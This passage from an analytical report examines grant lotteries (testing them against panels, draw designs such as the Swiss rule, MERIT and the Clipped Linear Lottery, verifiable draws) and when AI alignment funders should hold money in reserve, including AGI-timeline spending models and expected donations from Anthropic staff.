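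Applicants may find losing in a draw easier to accept than being rejected on merit. Shah said that early-career researchers liked being able to tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and missed out in the draw. His evidence was anecdotal, but a funder could check it by asking applicants who lost the draw and those rejected on merit whether they plan to apply again.

### Testing a lottery against a panel

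To find out whether a panel chooses better projects than a lottery, a funder needs to compare funded projects chosen by each method. In the example round, it could split the top 40 proposals at random into two groups of 20. It would fund the ten highest-scoring proposals in one group and ten drawn at random from the other. A few years later, experts would rate the results without knowing how the funder had chosen each project.

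Under the example's assumptions, the panel's choices would be better by about a third of a standard deviation. If the later ratings are as reliable as the average of three reviews, the funder would need about 200 grants of each kind, or 20 rounds, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A sealed ranking would give an answer much sooner. The panel ranks the same 40 proposals, the funder seals the ranking, and a draw picks all 20 winners. About half of the winners will be projects the panel would have funded. Because the draw doesn't depend on the ranking, these are a random sample of the panel's choices, and the other winners are a random sample of the projects it would have rejected. The funder can then check whether higher-ranked projects turned out better.

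| Test | Grants needed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, with a draw from the top 40 | about 400 | 20 |
| Sealed ranking, with a draw from the top 40 | about 60 | 3 |

The sealed ranking needs fewer grants because it compares the panel's choices with its rejections, and the gap between those two groups is larger than the gap between the choices and a random mixture. Three such rounds would lose about 10 units of value, or the equivalent of seven or eight grants out of 60. That is a large loss for one small funder, but it could be reasonable if several funders shared the loss and the results. If scores predict value less well than the example assumes, the test would need more grants, but each round would lose less.

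A narrow draw is almost impossible to test in this way. If the funder accepts the top ten outright and draws another ten from the next 20, the panel's choices for those last ten places would be only about 0.14 standard deviations better than the drawn ones. Detecting that difference would take about 1,000 grants chosen by each method. Small differences also matter less to the funder, so it could reasonably adopt a narrow draw without waiting for a trial.

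Austria and the Volkswagen Foundation could already do something similar, because each funds some projects on a jury's advice and others by lot. If the projects the jury chose do no better than those drawn by lot, the jury probably can't identify the best of the fundable proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation planned to compare the results and quality of completed projects in this way. The comparison is fair only if both groups receive similar grants and support and the people judging the results don't know which projects the jury chose.

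To measure how a lottery changes who applies, a funder would have to announce a draw for some calls and not others, and it would need many calls. A sealed ranking or two randomly chosen groups would not measure this, because every applicant responds to the same call. The British Academy's comparison between schemes is a more practical substitute.

The funder should also choose its main outcome and analysis plan before it sees any results. Tom Stafford, who leads a programme that helps funders run experiments, asks them to declare both in advance and to publish whatever they find (Stafford 2025, *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*). Choosing the main outcome in advance matters especially for lotteries, because a funder that measures diversity, novelty, citations and satisfaction will probably find that at least one of them has improved.

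### How well the results transfer to alignment

Barnett's list of organisations that had used a lottery by March 2025 has 16 entries, including Wellcome, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and several learned societies, but no alignment funders. The list is incomplete (it omits the foundation behind Freiraum), so an alignment funder may have used a lottery without appearing on it. The donor lotteries described earlier don't count as funding lotteries here.

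Some alignment grants are about the same size as those in the trials. The average grant at grantmaking.ai was $30,000, which is more than the British Academy pays but less than a New Zealand or Austrian grant. Alignment funders and the funders in the trials also both support early ideas with little evidence behind them. The Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 is well above this range, and applicants in Austria were much more doubtful about drawing lots for large grants.

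Alignment grants may differ from the grants in these trials more in who receives them than in their size. The Austrian scheme requires applicants to have at least a half-time job that the grant does not pay for, so those who lose the draw can continue as researchers. An alignment grant may be its recipient's only income, so losing would harm the applicant more and might lead them to leave the field. Winning could therefore have a much larger effect than it appeared to have in New Zealand, and a smaller trial might detect it.

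Poor projects may also do more harm in alignment. They might help people build more capable AI without making it safer, whereas a weak history project only wastes £10,000. The British Academy's threshold, which about 60 per cent of applicants pass, would probably be too low for an alignment funder. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed only about 16 per cent, which gives bad projects much less chance of winning by luck.

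The increase in applications is the finding most likely to apply to alignment grants, since it depends on how people judge their chances rather than on the subject. If grantmaking.ai announced a lottery and had the same 70 per cent rise as the British Academy, it would receive about 990 applications instead of 581. The increase could bring in promising newcomers, but a small team would have to screen every application before the draw.

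## Designing and running the draw

A funder that uses a lottery must decide which proposals enter, what chance each one gets and how staff run the draw. In the example round, these choices determine whether the draw loses no value or more than three units, where one unit is the value of an average proposal.

### Designs that funders already use

The British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand use the simplest design, an equal draw among all proposals above a quality threshold. Reviewers only have to decide whether each proposal qualifies, but the draw ignores everything else they know about it. Goldberg and colleagues argue that a funder should never reject a proposal while funding one that is clearly worse, and an equal draw can produce that result whenever both are above the threshold.

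A tie-break relies much less on chance. The funder follows the ranking and draws lots only if proposals at the funding line are tied. The Swiss National Science Foundation tried this in a fellowship scheme between 2018 and 2020, then extended it to all its schemes as a last resort, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate*. In the example round, about seven proposals typically share the average score at the line and compete for the last grant or two. Drawing among them loses nothing, but one extra point from one reviewer would still lift a proposal out of the tie and guarantee it a grant.

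Other funders accept the best proposals outright, reject the weakest and draw among those in the middle. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, describes such a system in *How we make decisions*. The top tier has priority, and staff divide the remaining money among the middle tier by random allocation or other methods. The Swedish research council Formas sorted applications to a 2025 call by a combined quality score and rejected 784 of them (77 per cent) without a draw (Formas, *Explore*, 2025).

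A funder can also stratify the draw by dividing the middle group by subject or type of applicant and drawing separately from each part. UKRI's *ESRC 24052023 Assessment Flow diagram* (2023) includes a stratified draw to keep the final set of projects diverse. An alignment funder could use one to prevent the draw from selecting only training programmes by chance.

### The Swiss rule for choosing who enters

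Someone still has to decide where the middle group starts and ends. In 2022, the Swiss foundation introduced a statistical method for this, according to the Center for Reproducible Science. Heyard and colleagues describe the method.

1. A model estimates each proposal's expected rank and an interval that has a 50 per cent chance of containing its true rank.
2. The foundation draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
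3. It funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse.
4. Proposals whose intervals cross the line enter an equal draw for the remaining grants.

Heyard and colleagues applied the rule to fellowship applications from February 2020. The medical panel discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The rule accepted five, rejected five and placed four in a draw for the last two fellowships. In three of the five panels, the gap at the funding line was clear enough that no draw was needed.

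The foundation chose 50 per cent intervals to keep draws small, because lotteries are controversial. Heyard and colleagues call this a political choice. The example round has noisier reviews than the foundation's main grant scheme, so even with 50 per cent intervals, only about ten proposals would win grants outright and another 36 would enter a draw for the remaining ten. That would lose about 1.6 units. With 95 per cent intervals, more than 80 of the 100 proposals would enter the draw.

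### Choosing for the worst case

Goldberg and colleagues designed their method, MERIT, for a funder that can give a range for each proposal's quality but can't say how likely each value in it is. The range might run from the lowest review score to the highest. It might also reflect doubt about what to value, such as how much weight an alignment funder should give to new theory compared with practical use.

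MERIT treats one proposal as better than another if its range lies entirely above the other's, and treats either as possibly better if the ranges overlap. Many complete rankings may be consistent with these ranges. MERIT sets the funding chances to make the expected number of truly top proposals among the winners as high as possible under the least favorable of these rankings.

This goal can require randomising, although maximising expected value never does. Suppose two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one grant. If the funder simply picks one, then in the worst case the other is better and it funds no top proposals. If it tosses a coin, it funds half a top proposal on average, whichever one is better.

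The four proposals used earlier to calculate reliability show how MERIT works with more options. Suppose the funder can afford two of them. It builds each proposal's range by leaving out one of the three reviews at a time and averaging the other two.

| Proposal | Scores | Range | Chance under MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 6 | 7.5 to 9 | 1 |
| B | 6, 7, 8 | 6.5 to 7.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 5, 5, 8 | 5 to 6.5 | 0.5 |
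| D | 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0 |

Ranges that touch count as overlapping. Only B could be better than A, so A must be one of the best two. A and B are both better than D, so D can't be one of the best two. Either B or C could take the other place, and MERIT gives them equal chances.

If the funder had used the lowest and highest reviews instead, all four ranges would have overlapped and every proposal would have had a 50 per cent chance, even though A averaged 8 and D 5. Such ranges would often be wide in practice. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* reports that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals in one Swiss call received at least one reviewer's vote above the funding boundary.

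In the simulations described earlier, MERIT found about as many of the truly best proposals as the Swiss lottery and the model's ranking did. Goldberg and colleagues then compared the methods' worst-case results, using reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences. MERIT did best throughout, as expected of a method that maximises worst-case performance. Its guaranteed share of top proposals was up to 19 percentage points higher than the Swiss rule's.

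The two methods nearly agreed on the Swiss grant data when they used the foundation's own intervals. Each would have put only about a dozen of the 353 proposals into a draw. They differed more on conference papers, which had fewer reviews each. In one test, the Swiss rule accepted 22 per cent of papers outright and put another 23 per cent into a draw, while MERIT accepted 11 per cent and put 32 per cent into a draw.

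MERIT's main weakness is that it uses only the order of the ranges. A funder that has estimated the reliability of its scores knows that one proposal is probably better than another and by roughly how much, but MERIT doesn't use that information. The method makes more sense when a funder is unsure which criteria matter, since more reviews or a better noise estimate wouldn't resolve that uncertainty.

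### Limiting the effect of one review

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, which the same three researchers published in May 2026, identifies a problem with all these designs. Small differences in score can matter a great deal at the edges of the draw, even though a lottery is supposed to make them matter less. Suppose eight candidates compete for two awards, and the funder accepts the best one outright and draws between the next two, who each have a 50 per cent chance. If a single reviewer then gives a fourth candidate one more point, that candidate may join the draw. Its chance would rise from zero to a third, and the other two candidates' chances would fall from a half to a third.

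With awards going to 10 per cent of candidates, the researchers searched real review data for the one-point change to a single review that would most alter a candidate's chance of an award.

| Data | Largest change under MERIT | Largest change under the Swiss rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, ICLR 2025 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Conference papers, NeurIPS 2024 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Swiss grant proposals | 0.47 | 0.92 |

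These are the worst changes they could find, so a typical change would have a much smaller effect. They also built the ranges by leaving out one review at a time, rather than using the Swiss foundation's own intervals, so the last column does not describe the foundation's rounds. The results are not a reason to follow the ranking instead, because one point can then move a proposal from certain rejection to certain funding.

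The Clipped Linear Lottery makes a candidate's chance of winning rise in a straight line with its score. Candidates scoring below a lower limit have no chance, and those scoring above an upper limit are certain to win. The funder chooses how steep the line is, then shifts it up or down until the chances add up to the number of awards.

The paper's example has four candidates, two awards and a slope of 2. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, produce the chances given in the paper.

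| Candidate | Score | Score × 2 | After subtracting 0.6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

Negative results become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The funder subtracts 0.6 because the four chances then add up to 2, the number of awards. If it subtracted 0.5, they would add up to 2.2. If candidate 3's score rose slightly to 0.75, the funder would have to subtract 0.65. Candidate 3's chance would rise from 0.8 to 0.85 and candidate 2's would fall from 0.2 to 0.15, with no sudden jump.

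Drawing with unequal chances takes only one random number. The funder lays the chances end to end on a line, so that candidate 2 covers 0 to 0.2, candidate 3 covers 0.2 to 1 and candidate 4 covers 1 to 2. It then picks a random number between 0 and 1, adds 1 to get a second number, and funds the candidates whose ranges contain the two numbers. If the first number is 0.35, the second is 1.35, and candidates 3 and 4 win. If the first is below 0.2, candidates 2 and 4 win.

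In the example round, the funder might let a proposal's chance of funding rise from zero at an average score of about 6.4 to 100% at about 7.9. It would fund around seven proposals outright and draw 13 from the next 30. This loses about 0.5 units, less than the 0.7 lost by drawing ten grants from 20 proposals with equal odds, because stronger proposals have a better chance. A proposal could never lose to one whose average score was more than 1.5 points lower.

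A much gentler slope would cause a large loss. The paper describes it as natural to make chances roughly as stable as average scores. At the gentlest slope it suggests, a proposal with an average of 10 would have a chance only 50 percentage points higher than one with an average of 1. Nearly all 100 proposals in the example would enter the draw, and the round would lose almost eight units.

The Clipped Linear Lottery also never lowers a proposal's chance of funding when the budget grows, which the Swiss rule and MERIT sometimes do. Goldberg and colleagues found that funding 90 Swiss grants instead of 89 would have cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 per cent under the Swiss rule. This could matter to a funder like the UK AI Security Institute, whose budget grew during its first round.

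The next table compares the designs. The costs are for the example round, and the last column shows how much one extra point on one review could change a proposal's chance of being funded.

| Design | Information needed | Cost in units | Largest change in a chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking | Average scores | 0 | 1 |
| Tie-break at the line | Average scores | 0 | nearly 1 |
| Equal draw from the top 40 | A yes or no for each proposal | 3.3 | about 0.5 |
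| Ten direct awards, then ten drawn from the next 20 | Three groups | 0.7 | about 0.5 |
| Swiss rule with 50 per cent intervals | All scores and a statistical model | 1.6 | about 0.7 |
| MERIT | A range for each proposal | small in simulations with reliable reviews | 0.3 to 0.5 in the tests above |
| Clipped Linear Lottery over 1.5 points | Scores on a scale the funder trusts | 0.5 | about 0.2 |

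Most alignment funders that want a draw could choose between the two cheapest designs that do more than break ties. In the first, a fund manager sorts proposals into three groups without scoring them. In the second, a funder that already has average scores runs the Clipped Linear Lottery in a spreadsheet. This costs slightly less than the first design, and a single review has less effect on a proposal's chance of funding.

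### Fixing the rule and the pool

Before anyone sees a score, the funder should write down the whole rule, including any threshold, interval width or slope. Otherwise, staff could widen the draw to let in a proposal they like. The rule should also cover what happens if more proposals earn direct awards than the funder can afford, or if money is left after the draw.

Formas' *Frequently asked questions about Explore 2025* (2025) told applicants that a draw would replace the panel meeting. Formas explained the change again in *Explore puts chance to work* (2025) while reviewers were still assessing the applications. The University of Leeds also set its rules in advance, but Davies and Ingram report that one of them allowed organisers to repeat the draw if the winners came disproportionately from a privileged group. The organisers did not use this rule. A stratified draw would be a better way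 to address such an imbalance, because a redraw lets staff throw out a result they dislike. The process has already gone wrong if staff want to adjust a rule once they know who it would help.

Before the draw, staff should remove ineligible proposals and any that might do harm. The funder should be willing to pay for every proposal left in the pool. One test is to ask reviewers whether they hope any entry loses. If they do, they should settle their doubts about it before the draw. If the funder vetoes a winner afterwards, the screening has failed, and another applicant may have lost to a project that could never have received the money. From October 2026, UKRI is using interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards, and an alignment funder could interview applicants for its riskiest grants before they enter the pool.

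### Grants of different sizes

At Leeds, the first project drawn took so much of the remaining money that the other five in the draw got nothing, and £18,000 of the £400,000 fund was left over.

Skipping projects that don't fit the remaining budget spends more of the money but favours small requests. Suppose a funder has $300,000 left for one request of $300,000 and six of $50,000. If staff put the seven in random order and fund each one that still fits, the large project has a one in seven chance, because it wins only if it comes first. Each small project has a six in seven chance. The funder could instead toss a coin between funding the large project and funding all six small ones, which would give every applicant a one in two chance.

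When requests vary more in size, it is easier to divide the pool into size bands and give each band its own budget. Goldberg and colleagues suggest entering a large request in MERIT as several identical smaller ones. This works only if the funder can pay for part of a project, and it may give applicants a reason to misstate their costs. There may be a problem with the draw if the winners' average request is much smaller than the pool's, or if a lot of money is left over.

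### Split and duplicate applications

A draw rewards people for entering more than once. Under the Swiss rule in the example round, one entry has a 28 per cent chance of winning, while two entries give a 48 per cent chance that at least one wins. An applicant could benefit from splitting a project in two or asking a colleague to submit a version of it. AI tools make the extra applications easy to write.

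The funder can limit each person to one entry as project leader and require applicants to list related proposals. Staff should compare the teams, budgets and text of all proposals in the pool, and combine entries that describe the same work. Two independent groups with similar ideas should keep separate entries. UKRI plans to work with universities and other research organisations to limit the number of applications to some of its busiest calls, but many alignment researchers don't belong to such an organisation, so the funder would have to do the checking itself. A rise in applications without a similar rise in the number of different applicants suggests that people are submitting extra entries to improve their odds.

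### Making the draw verifiable

Leeds used a short computer script to put the numbers 1 to 6 in random order, pasted them beside the project numbers in a spreadsheet and sorted the list. The method is fair, but an outsider couldn't tell whether staff had run the script once or kept running it until they liked the result. The Swiss foundation instead draws papers from a glass jar in public.

A small funder can get similar protection online. Before the draw, it publishes a list of anonymous entry numbers, their chances and the exact method for turning a random number into winners. It also specifies that the random number will come from a future event it can't control, such as a particular national lottery draw. Anyone can then repeat the calculation. The funder's draw fails if an outsider can't get the same list of winners, or if staff reran it for a reason the rule didn't cover.

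### Telling applicants and keeping records

Applicants should learn whether reviewers rejected their proposal or it qualified and lost the draw. Leeds tried to make this distinction, but its letters were vague. It told applicants who lost the draw that their proposals were fundable but fell below the threshold of available funds, and told those whom reviewers had rejected only that it had not selected their proposals. One applicant couldn't tell which group they were in. Davies and Ingram recommend clearer wording and a list of reviewers' decisions on each criterion.

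The letter should also say whether the applicant can reapply. It seems reasonable to let someone who lost the draw resubmit the same proposal, and to ask someone whose proposal fell below the quality bar to revise it first. If applicants who lost the draw rewrite proposals that reviewers had no complaints about, they have probably misunderstood the letter.

The funder should ask for permission and lasting contact details on the application form so that it can follow up losers as well as winners. If chances were unequal, it also needs to record each entry's exact chance. Winners of a Clipped Linear Lottery will have higher scores than losers on average, so a simple comparison would attribute earlier differences to the grants. The usual correction gives more weight to unlikely results. A winner that had a 20 per cent chance of winning counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), and a loser that had the same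 chance counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8). The comparison should leave out proposals that were certain to win or lose.

The main warning sign at this stage is a gap in response rates between winners and losers. If 90 per cent of winners answer a survey a year later but only 40 per cent of losers do, the losers who reply may be mostly those who stayed in the field, which would make the grants look less useful than they were.

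## Holding money in reserve

A funder that doubts its ranking of proposals near the funding line can skip the last few grants and save the money. Whether that is wise depends on what the money could do later, which has little to do with how noisy the scores are.

### The rule for waiting

A funder should keep a dollar if its expected value in a later round, after allowing for the value lost by waiting, is higher than the value of the marginal grant today. In the example round, the marginal grant is worth about 1.316 units. If waiting a year makes any grant 10 per cent less valuable, next year's marginal grant must be worth 1.316 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.46 units, to match it. Only about 11 per cent of proposals have an estimated value that high, so for waiting to break even, next year's funding line, counting the money carried over, must fall near the top 11 per cent of proposals instead of the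 top 20 per cent.

That would take about 180 proposals competing for 20 grants, or a round in which every proposal was about 0.15 units better. The table shows how the requirement changes with how much value is lost to delay.

| Effect of waiting a year | Value the later marginal grant must have | Where the next line must fall | Proposals needed for 20 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 per cent | 1.20 | Top 30 per cent | about 67 |
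| No effect | 1.32 | Top 20 per cent | 100 |
| Loss of 5 per cent | 1.38 | Top 15 per cent | about 130 |
| Loss of 10 per cent | 1.46 | Top 11 per cent | about 180 |
| Loss of 20 per cent | 1.64 | Top 4 per cent | about 470 |
| Loss of 30 per cent | 1.88 | Top 1 per cent | about 2,100 |

The requirement rises steeply because very good proposals are rare in a bell curve. In the earlier case, where each standard deviation multiplies a proposal's value by 2.7, a 10 per cent loss would require a cutoff no stricter than the top 16 per cent in the next round. Waiting is easier to justify when a slightly more selective round would fund much better work.

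A fall in income is the clearest reason to carry money over. Suppose the funder has money for 20 grants this year but expects new money for only five next year. It receives 100 similar proposals each year, and a grant loses 10 per cent of its value if delayed until next year. The funder should make 17 grants now and eight next year. The three grants it gives up are worth about 4.0 units, and the three it adds are worth about 4.2 after the loss. Even when new money falls by three quarters, the best reserve adds only 0.2 units, or about a sixth of the value of one grant.

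### How the cutoff moves with money and time

Many alignment funders decide on proposals as they arrive, so they can't compare this month's marginal grant with next month's. This is a dynamic knapsack problem, in which a funder with a fixed budget must accept or reject each request before seeing the next. *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Kleywegt and Papastavrou, 1998) solves versions in which requests cost the same but differ in value, waiting has a cost, and leftover money is worth something at the end. It lists selecting investment projects as one application.

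A small example has three rounds, with one proposal in each. Every proposal costs the same, and its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. There is no penalty for waiting, and money left over at the end is worth nothing. The funder can find the best cutoffs by working backwards from the last round.

In the last round, a funder with money left should accept any proposal, which yields 1 on average. With two rounds left and money for one grant, it should therefore accept only a proposal worth more than 1. Half of proposals pass this cutoff, and those are worth 1.5 on average. Otherwise the funder waits and gets 1 on average, so its expected return with two rounds left is 1.25. The cutoff with three rounds left is therefore 1.25.

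If a funder has three rounds left and money for two grants, rejecting the first proposal leaves enough to fund both later ones, worth 2 in total. Accepting it leaves money for one grant over the two remaining rounds, worth 1.25. The first proposal therefore needs to be worth only the difference, 0.75, to justify funding it.

| Rounds left | Cutoff with money for one grant | Cutoff with money for two | Cutoff with money for three |
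|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cutoff is higher when more time is left and lower when more money is left. A funder that starts with money for two grants and makes one in the first round should raise its cutoff from 0.75 to 1. If it rejects the first proposal, it should accept the next two. *Heuristic Policies for Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Time-Varying Random Demand* (Lu, 2018) confirmed that these patterns hold for equal-sized requests even when the distribution of their values changes over time.

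The cutoffs are lower when waiting reduces the value of a grant. If each round of waiting reduces it by 10 per cent, the 1.25 in the table becomes 1.08. The cutoffs are higher when the funder has a good use for leftover money. If it could pass the money to another fund that would get 0.5 from it, the cutoff in the last round would be 0.5 instead of 0. A quality bar also raises the cutoffs, because it keeps the funder from making a poor grant just to spend what is left.

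Real requests also differ in size. *Reoptimization in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem* (Arlotto, Kuo and Xie, 2026) compares the best possible policy with two simple ones when requests differ in size but are equally valuable. The first simple policy fixes a maximum size at the start. The second recalculates the maximum for each request, so that accepting everything below it would, on average, exactly use up the remaining budget.

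If request sizes are spread evenly between zero and the whole budget, the second rule accepts any request up to √(2x ÷ k) of the original budget, where x is the share of the budget left and k is the number of requests still to come. With the full budget left and 200 requests to come, the maximum is 10 per cent. After 100 requests, it is still 10 per cent if half the money is left, 7 per cent if a quarter is left and 12 per cent if three quarters is left.

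When there are many requests, both rules fund almost as many on average as the best policy does, but the variance of the fixed rule's results is about 36 per cent higher. Recalculating matches the best policy in both respects. A fund manager therefore needs only a cutoff that they update as the money and the year run down, not a complicated program. Forecasting how many good proposals will arrive is harder, and the mathematical results assume that this number is known.

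### When uncertainty is a reason to wait

Holding money in reserve helps only if waiting brings better proposals or new information. The gain from being able to decide later with either is called option value. Noisy reviews alone don't justify a reserve, because two proposals that are hard to tell apart now will be just as hard to tell apart next year if nothing changes, and next year's new proposals will have noisy scores too.

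Even perfect information may not be worth a long delay. A proposal at the funding line has an expected value of 1.32, but its true value could easily be 0.33 higher or lower. Suppose the funder would know the true value exactly after a year. It would then fund the proposal if it were worth more than 1.32, and otherwise fund another proposal worth 1.32. This yields 1.45 on average. Waiting reduces that by 10 per cent to 1.30, slightly less than the 1.32 expected from making the grant today.

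Information is worth more when a few proposals are far better than the rest. Under the steeper scale used above, learning each project's true value would justify waiting if the delay reduced that value by less than about 21 per cent. But a funder seldom learns a project's true value by leaving it unfunded. It might learn whether a new AI model makes the project pointless, or whether a similar project elsewhere has failed. Three more reviews would also help, but the funder can buy those within weeks.

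A staged grant often gives the funder the same information sooner. The funder could pay for a six-month pilot now and hold most of the money until the pilot ends, releasing it if the pilot meets a target agreed in advance. This suits experiments with early results better than theoretical work, which may show nothing after six months but succeed later.

### How urgent alignment research is

How much a funder loses by waiting depends mainly on the chance that research will arrive too late to matter. The funder can weigh this chance against the return on the money it holds. If investments return 8.5 per cent a year and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the work becomes useless, a dollar kept for a year retains 1.085 × 0.9, or about 98 per cent of its value. If the chance is 20 per cent, it retains 87 per cent.

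Early work can also make later work more productive. A researcher trained this year can train others next year, and a new organisation needs time to hire before it can use a large grant. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that could turn to other problems if advanced AI takes longer. Some work intended for long timelines also needs to start now. Building a strong AI safety community in China, for example, will probably take many years.

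The case for holding money back is that funders and researchers will know more later, and today's work may go out of date. Researchers can't study future AI systems directly until someone builds them. Testing a method on this year's models might be worth less than testing it on next year's, although the researchers might not be ready to run next year's test if they haven't run this year's.

The most detailed attempt to combine these considerations is Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their model treats everyone who funds work on AI risk as a single funder, which chooses each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows. The funder's aim is to make the following sum, taken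 over all future years, as large as possible:

chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it goes well, given the research and influence built up by then × a discount

The 2 per cent annual discount allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra work helps little when preparation is very low, a lot in the middle and little again near the top.

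In the main version of Cook and Corlouer's model, the stock of research gains an amount each year proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3, and loses about 3 per cent of the existing stock. Doubling a year's spending therefore produces only 23 per cent more new research, which is the main reason to spread spending over time. Influence has even lower returns and loses about a quarter of its stock each year, but it becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, which favours buying some early. They assume that money grows by 20 per cent a year at first, including gifts from new donors, and eventually by 8.5 per cent.

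The table shows the average share of capital that the model's funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures for the hard cases are ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different values in different places.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | Even odds by 2040 | Even odds by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 per cent | 18 per cent | 15 per cent |
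| Medium | 30 per cent | 12 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Hard | 35 per cent | 6 to 8 per cent | 5 to 9 per cent |

They estimated that the funders they had in mind were spending at most 3 per cent. Compared with a constant 4 per cent, the best spending schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39 per cent in the medium case with early AGI, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with AGI around 2050.

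The exact rates deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is how it treats research funded by others. They also assume constant returns to spending, although they think funders in 2022 had too few staff to assess grants and too few large projects to support. They based their starting estimate of $4 billion for AI risk on a total of $32.3 billion across effective altruism. That total included $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, the month after the model was published.

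*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a rival model and finds a much lower best spending rate, never above 5 per cent a year even if AGI is likely to arrive soon. Its author says the model isn't correct but thinks it may still be right in the ways that matter. Two reasonable sets of assumptions can therefore lead to spending rates that differ by a factor of seven in an urgent case.

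Both models still favour spending faster when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. A funder that in late 2026 gives even odds of AGI by 2030 has four years left, not the eight that Cook and Corlouer assumed, so it should probably spend faster than their first column suggests. But even if it spent 35 per cent of its capital in a year, about two thirds would remain. This is relevant to a foundation with many years of money, whereas a small fund that raises its budget annually has no such capital to spread out, so its choice is closer to the simple rule for the marginal grant.

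### Money expected from AI company staff

Expected donations give alignment funders another reason to spend early. If much more money arrives next year and the number of good proposals doesn't grow as fast, the funding line will move down the list and the marginal grant will be worth less. In the example, doubling next year's money for the same 100 proposals would lower the value of the marginal grant from 1.32 to about 1.10. Including the 10 per cent lost by waiting, a dollar kept until then would do a quarter less good than one spent on today's marginal grant. If the number of proposals also doubled, the line would stay at the top 20 per cent and the dollar would lose only the 10 per cent.

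Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher, made this case in December 2025, when Anthropic's staff seemed likely to become major donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Kaufman planned to adjust his own giving accordingly. If other donors will give a group $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 raises its income by 10 per cent now but by only 1 per cent next year. If each 1 per cent increase in income does about the same amount of good, the early gift does ten times as much good. It can also help the group hire and plan so that it is ready to use the larger sum.

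In September 2026, Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* described the next wave of funding as dependent on two stock-market listings. Part of that money is now closer, since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) compares the sources of expected donations using TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion at a share price of about $95. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the same shares were worth about $144 billion.

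| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving the money away |
| Shares pledged by staff | $23bn at $95 | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | $53bn at $95 | Depends on the share price |
| Founders' pledges of 80 per cent of their shares | $112bn at $83 (not in the total) | Not legally binding, and founders can't sell some shares for up to a year |

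The restrictions on sales may end earlier if Anthropic publishes certain quarterly results first. But Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that nonprofits aren't counting on an immediate windfall. Staff may also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to working charities.

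Nobody knows how much will go to alignment. The donors may prefer global health, animal welfare or other causes, and the Public Benefit Fund hasn't said enough about its plans for an alignment funder to rely on it. But even a small share would matter. If 5 per cent of the roughly $70 billion in staff pledges and matches went to AI safety over five years, the field would receive about $700 million a year, more than a third of what Manifund expects all the main funders to give in 2026.

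The first doubts about Kaufman's argument were over whether Anthropic would list its shares at all, and the listing has settled those. But the share price could still collapse, and people who mean to give large sums often take years to start. David Callahan, founder of the publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that newly rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy.

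Large funders can also anticipate these donations. If they spend more before the money arrives, they leave fewer of the opportunities that Kaufman wants smaller donors to fund. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected donations. Each funder gains less from spending early as more funders do the same.

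New money will not reach every group equally. Model Evaluation and Threat Research doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, and Transformer predicts that groups campaigning to pause AI development will receive little from Anthropic's staff. A funder that mainly supports such groups has less reason to expect its marginal grant to lose value, so it has a weaker case for spending its reserve before 2027.

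Uncertainty about the donations isn't by itself a reason to wait. Suppose the funder will have enough money next year to fund 40 of 100 proposals or, in a shortage, only five. The marginal grant would be worth 1.10 with 40 grants and 1.62 with five. If the two outcomes are equally likely and delay reduces the value by 10 per cent, a reserved dollar would be worth 1.22, still less than the 1.32 available today. The funder would need to think a shortage at least 70 per cent likely before keeping the money for new proposals.

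### Reserves that keep promises

Money a funder has already committed is a different kind of reserve, and the rule for waiting doesn't apply to it. If a researcher left a job for a two-year grant, the second year's payment isn't available for a better proposal. A funder that counts it as spare money will overestimate what it can afford.

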